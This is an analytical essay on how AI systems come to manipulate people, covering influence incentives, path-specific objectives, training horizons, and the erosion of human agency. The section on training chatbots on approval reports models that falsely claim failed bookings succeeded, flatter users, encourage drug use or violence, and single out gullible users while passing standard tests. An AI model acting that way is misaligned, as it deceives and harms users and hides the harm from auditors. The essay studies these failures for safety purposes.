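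The lie about the hotel rooms is a hard case because it has so little effect. Anyone who objects to deception as such will condemn it anyway, which seems right. But even if the size of a lie's effect doesn't determine whether it is wrong, it matters for deciding what to fix first. A company that finds two lies in its product and can fix only one this week should probably start with the one that misleads more people.

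To show that a system exploits weaknesses, a researcher has to know what those weaknesses are and whether the system responds to them. One test is to compare how the system treats two users who are identical except for the weakness. This test would flag a betting app that sends late-night offers only to people who chase their losses. It would also flag a tutoring program that gives shorter lessons to pupils who lose concentration easily, even though the shorter lessons help them. The test detects targeting, but to call that exploitation, the researcher must also judge whether it harms the person.

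The 2023 paper cites a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. So the criterion again requires a comparison with a baseline of what would otherwise have happened, as well as a view of what is good for her.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning is hard to apply to influence that works on feelings. Most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, yet the pictures don't seem clearly manipulative. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations, largely because people leave the form as it is. Some would call this a harmless or even beneficial nudge, and others would say it wrongs people by bypassing their judgement.

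Researchers could partly test how an AI persuades people by giving some participants a sound argument and others a flawed one of the same length and tone. If both arguments change people's views equally, the quality of the reasons probably isn't what persuades them. But a difference would not show that feelings played no part. Feelings can also help people reason, for example by making a smoker take seriously a risk he already knew about.

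### Intent and legitimate change

Intent is supposed to distinguish a system that manipulates people systematically from one that does so once by chance. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't imply that the AI is conscious. One possible test they point to is whether the system would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. Suppose developers retrain a flattering chatbot with users who give flattery low ratings, and it stops flattering them. That would suggest that it had flattered people because of the ratings.

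The 2023 paper cites Baron's view that someone can manipulate others without intending to, as long as he intends to get his way and is reckless about how he does it. This view fits AI systems well, since training can optimize for high ratings regardless of how the system gets them.

A list of forbidden methods doesn't define an acceptable change of values. The researcher Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Her approach emphasises self-determination, meaning roughly that people should be able to take an active part in how their values change. This would explain why someone might accept a taste for opera acquired through listening but not one acquired through hypnosis. A listener can stop, compare opera with other music and hear from people who hate it. To apply this standard, a researcher would need to know whether people could have noticed, questioned and stopped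 the change while it was happening. Children are a difficult case because they have little say in how their upbringing shapes their values, yet few people would call all upbringing illegitimate.

We also can't tell how much influence a system's methods had just by condemning them. Suppose 30 percent of people would support a policy without a chatbot, and 50 percent support it after a conversation that mixes good arguments with false claims. To measure the effect of the false claims, researchers need a third group that talks to the same chatbot with those claims removed. If 46 percent of that group support the policy, the false claims added 4 of the 20 points. If 50 percent do, the false claims had no net effect on support. The chatbot still lied, so we can object to its methods even if they had no influence in the sense of Definition 6.

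### Two definitions of an incentive

Developers can't easily measure intent, but they can ask what their training objective rewards. One answer is Carroll and colleagues' test for an influence incentive, which their 2024 paper states as Definition 7:

P(path | π*) ≠ P(path | π_noop) for every optimal policy π*.

The word "every" matters because an objective that gave the same reward whatever the AI did would make all policies optimal, including inaction, and so would create no incentive.

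Everitt and colleagues had earlier defined a different idea, the *instrumental control incentive*. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points stand for the AI's decisions and its reward. The AI can have an incentive to control a person's beliefs only if arrows lead from its action to the beliefs and from the beliefs to its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the exact condition. We imagine that the AI follows an optimal policy but the person's beliefs are what they would have been after some other action. If replacing the beliefs in this way changes the expected reward, the AI has an instrumental control incentive over them.

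The two definitions give different results in a hypothetical case from the 2024 paper, where the objective rewards only randomness. The best policy for Bob's AI is then to toss a fair coin at every step. This influences Bob, and no other policy is optimal, so there is an incentive under Definition 7. But the reward would be the same whatever happened to Bob, so there is no instrumental control incentive. Under Everitt and colleagues' approach, his conversion would count as an accidental side effect.

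Other objectives also separate the definitions, in both directions. The table assumes four steps:

| What the objective rewards | Bob at the start | Does every optimal policy influence him? | Does the reward depend on the AI's effect on him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's ratings at the time | natural | yes | yes |
| Randomness alone | natural | yes | no |
| His initial self's ratings | conspiracy theorist | yes | no |
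| One point per step at which Bob is natural | natural | no | yes |

In the third row, the AI keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist because his initial self rates the content highly. It gets no extra reward for his staying that way, so reward lock-in counts as a side effect here. In the fourth row, the reward depends on Bob's state, but the AI can get all of it by leaving him alone.

Definition 7 predicts what happens to people if training succeeds, which anyone deciding whether to release a system needs to know. The instrumental control incentive shows why training favours influence, and so suggests which connection to remove.

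### Hiding the path through the person

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing that connection from the objective. They call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer decides which parts of the situation are delicate.
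2. The developer picks a default, such as inaction or random recommendations, and predicts how the delicate parts would develop under it.
3. The training process scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate parts developed in this default way, whatever the action really does to them.
4. The AI learns to maximise this score, which they call a *path-specific objective*.

In their example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the score for the short path is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason,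 however, the agent takes the short path. It has no incentive to keep the person's position constant, unlike an agent that is penalized for every change.

Bob's case shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. If the AI maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time, with his future states treated as delicate and inaction as the default, it leaves him alone. Natural Bob dislikes the content, and the AI can no longer count the high ratings he would give after being converted.

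Now suppose Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. He wants conspiracy content, so the AI shows it to him, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Farquhar and colleagues restart the prediction from the person's current state at each decision, so the AI faces the same choice at the next step and makes it again. After four steps Bob still hasn't recovered, though without the AI he would have recovered by the second. The AI gives him what he wants at each moment, and nothing in the objective rewards keeping him a conspiracy theorist.

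Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated recommender with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. The recommender earned a point for each click, and users became more interested in the topics it showed them. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty through good service. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in interests without much loss of accuracy. But interests still changed, as they did somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. An accurate recommender keeps showing people topics they already like, which in this simulation makes them like those topics more.

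So the method keeps people safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call this property *stability* and say it is hard to prove. They give the example of a user who is most interested in content that would radicalise him, so a recommender would radicalise him even if it had no incentive to do so.

The method also depends on the choice of default, so it doesn't avoid the problem of the baseline. Experiments alone can determine the quantities it needs only for effects within a single step. For other effects, developers have to calculate them in a simulation or make further assumptions, so errors in a model of users can carry over into the objective.

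### How far ahead the objective looks

Another possible remedy is to shorten the horizon, since a system that ignores the future can't plan to benefit from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that the horizon affects influence in three ways, not all in the same direction.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 conversations to make someone dependent on a chatbot, a system that learns from only 5 conversations at a time can't learn the whole strategy. The same limit would stop a tutor from learning to teach an idea that takes 20 lessons.

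A longer horizon can also make influence more rewarding for the AI. The AI loses points at the first step by converting Bob, and under real-time reward it needs three steps to gain more than it lost. Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this to a person with two possible reward functions, who starts with one and, once influenced, can never return to it. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step in the long run after influencing this person than it ever could without doing so, then every policy that maximises real-time reward influences them when the horizon is long enough. This is because the loss from influencing them is limited, while the gain keeps accumulating. If the AI loses 500 points by influencing a user and then gains an extra 0.1 points per step, it recovers the loss after 5,000 steps.

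The theorem applies only when influence brings a lasting gain and distant rewards count as much as immediate ones, so it doesn't imply that every long-horizon system will influence people. Many training methods give distant rewards less weight. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, an endless gain of 0.1 points per step adds up to only about 10 points, which is too little to make up for the 500 points lost through the influence.

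The remaining effect is in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include later losses that a short one leaves out. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which wins attention now but leaves readers disillusioned with later recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that a recommender earns 5 points when it shows a trusting reader ordinary news and 8 when it shows her clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, it earns only 2 points per step, whatever it shows her.

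| Plan | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary news | 5 | 15 |
| Clickbait from the start | 8 | 12 |
| Ordinary news, then clickbait at the last step | – | 18 |

A one-step system chooses clickbait. A three-step system shows clickbait only at the last step, when it can no longer reduce later rewards. The paper's own solution has the same pattern. A system that makes a new three-step plan after every step never reaches the last step of a plan, so it would keep showing her ordinary news.

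According to the 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The 2023 paper on manipulation points out that longer horizons also allow slower and less visible forms of influence. It adds that a short horizon in the code may not stop the whole system from optimising for long-term results. If a company trains many versions to predict the next click and keeps whichever raises profits most over a year, this selection can favour versions that change users over that year.

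### Training chatbots on approval

Experiments with language models show that training can reward manipulation even over a very short horizon. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model. Conversations had only one or two rounds.

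In one setting, users wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted support for it, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

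The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy setting *gameable*, meaning they would reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and treated the rest appropriately. It gave different replies to two almost identical users, one of whom had traits that suggested gullibility. The test with matched users looks for this kind of direct evidence of targeting.

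Targeting also makes harm hard to find. If a chatbot harms every gameable user and nobody else, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. The influence measured across all users could be tiny even if a small group suffers badly. The harmful models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

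Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking.

Williams and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning. The models nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer, so it is poor evidence of the model's intentions, good or bad.

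The main limitation is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The experiments show what training can do when users approve of replies that are bad for them, but not how often real users do this. The models were also small by today's standards. Attempts to train over as many as ten rounds were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so they don't show how longer horizons affect chatbots.

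Later evidence from real products suggests that the concern is realistic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its pre-release tests had not caught the problem. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

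Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval to Claude conversations flagged for potential distortion. This suggests the same conclusion, though they didn't train a model on that approval. A better-controlled experiment would train two copies of a current model that differ only in whether users' ratings are part of the reward, then compare how each affects people.

### What people can still decide

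A system could avoid lies and hidden tactics, give people what they want, and still leave them less able to run their own lives. For example, a woman who follows a navigation app's directions for ten years may no longer be able to find her way across her own city. She likes the app and would choose it again, so a record of her preferences might show no influence.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that developers should protect agency directly. They define agency as people's capacity to be effective in the world, which requires being able to predict what their actions will do and to bring about change. An AI that serves people's intentions can also shape those intentions, and they argue that reducing people's agency eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy them. For example, an assistant might keep recommending a few options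 until its user stops considering the others. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to evaluate long-term agency separately from reward and to count its loss as a harm.

It seems too quick to conclude that any system that can shape intentions will reduce agency. Whether it does depends on the objective, the horizon and how easily the system can change people, as Bob's case shows. But Mitelut and colleagues are right that satisfied intentions are weak evidence of agency if the system helped to form them.

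Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study groups rather than individuals in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They use the idea of a *decisive coalition*, a set of decision-makers who can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

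In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of the ten is entirely human. The three remaining people must then all agree to decide anything without an AI's vote.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose agency: people may lose their places in decisions, AI systems may gain places, or AI systems may control which options people consider. The last is the easiest to overlook. If five people vote on a shortlist that an AI drew up, a count of the voters shows no change, even if the AI left out the option they would have preferred.

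They also identify an end point, at which a single minimal coalition decides everything. This structure alone doesn't show that people have lost control, since a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, which is all its members. Who belongs to the coalitions matters at least as much as how many there are.

These accounts need a baseline only for some claims. Checking a rule that every decisive coalition on a parole board must include at least two people requires no comparison, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider such thresholds for high-stakes decisions. But the claim that AI *reduced* people's agency does need a baseline. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend monitoring coalitions over time, which uses the starting state as the baseline. Evaluators can then mistakenly blame AI for other changes, such as budget cuts that shrink a board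 in the year it adopts an AI adviser.

Agency also can't just mean having more options. When Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future orders for fast food, she gives up options on purpose, and an assistant that preserved all of them would have to ignore her request. If giving up an option can be an exercise of agency, the assistant has to know whether she made the request freely, which requires judging what influenced her when she made it.
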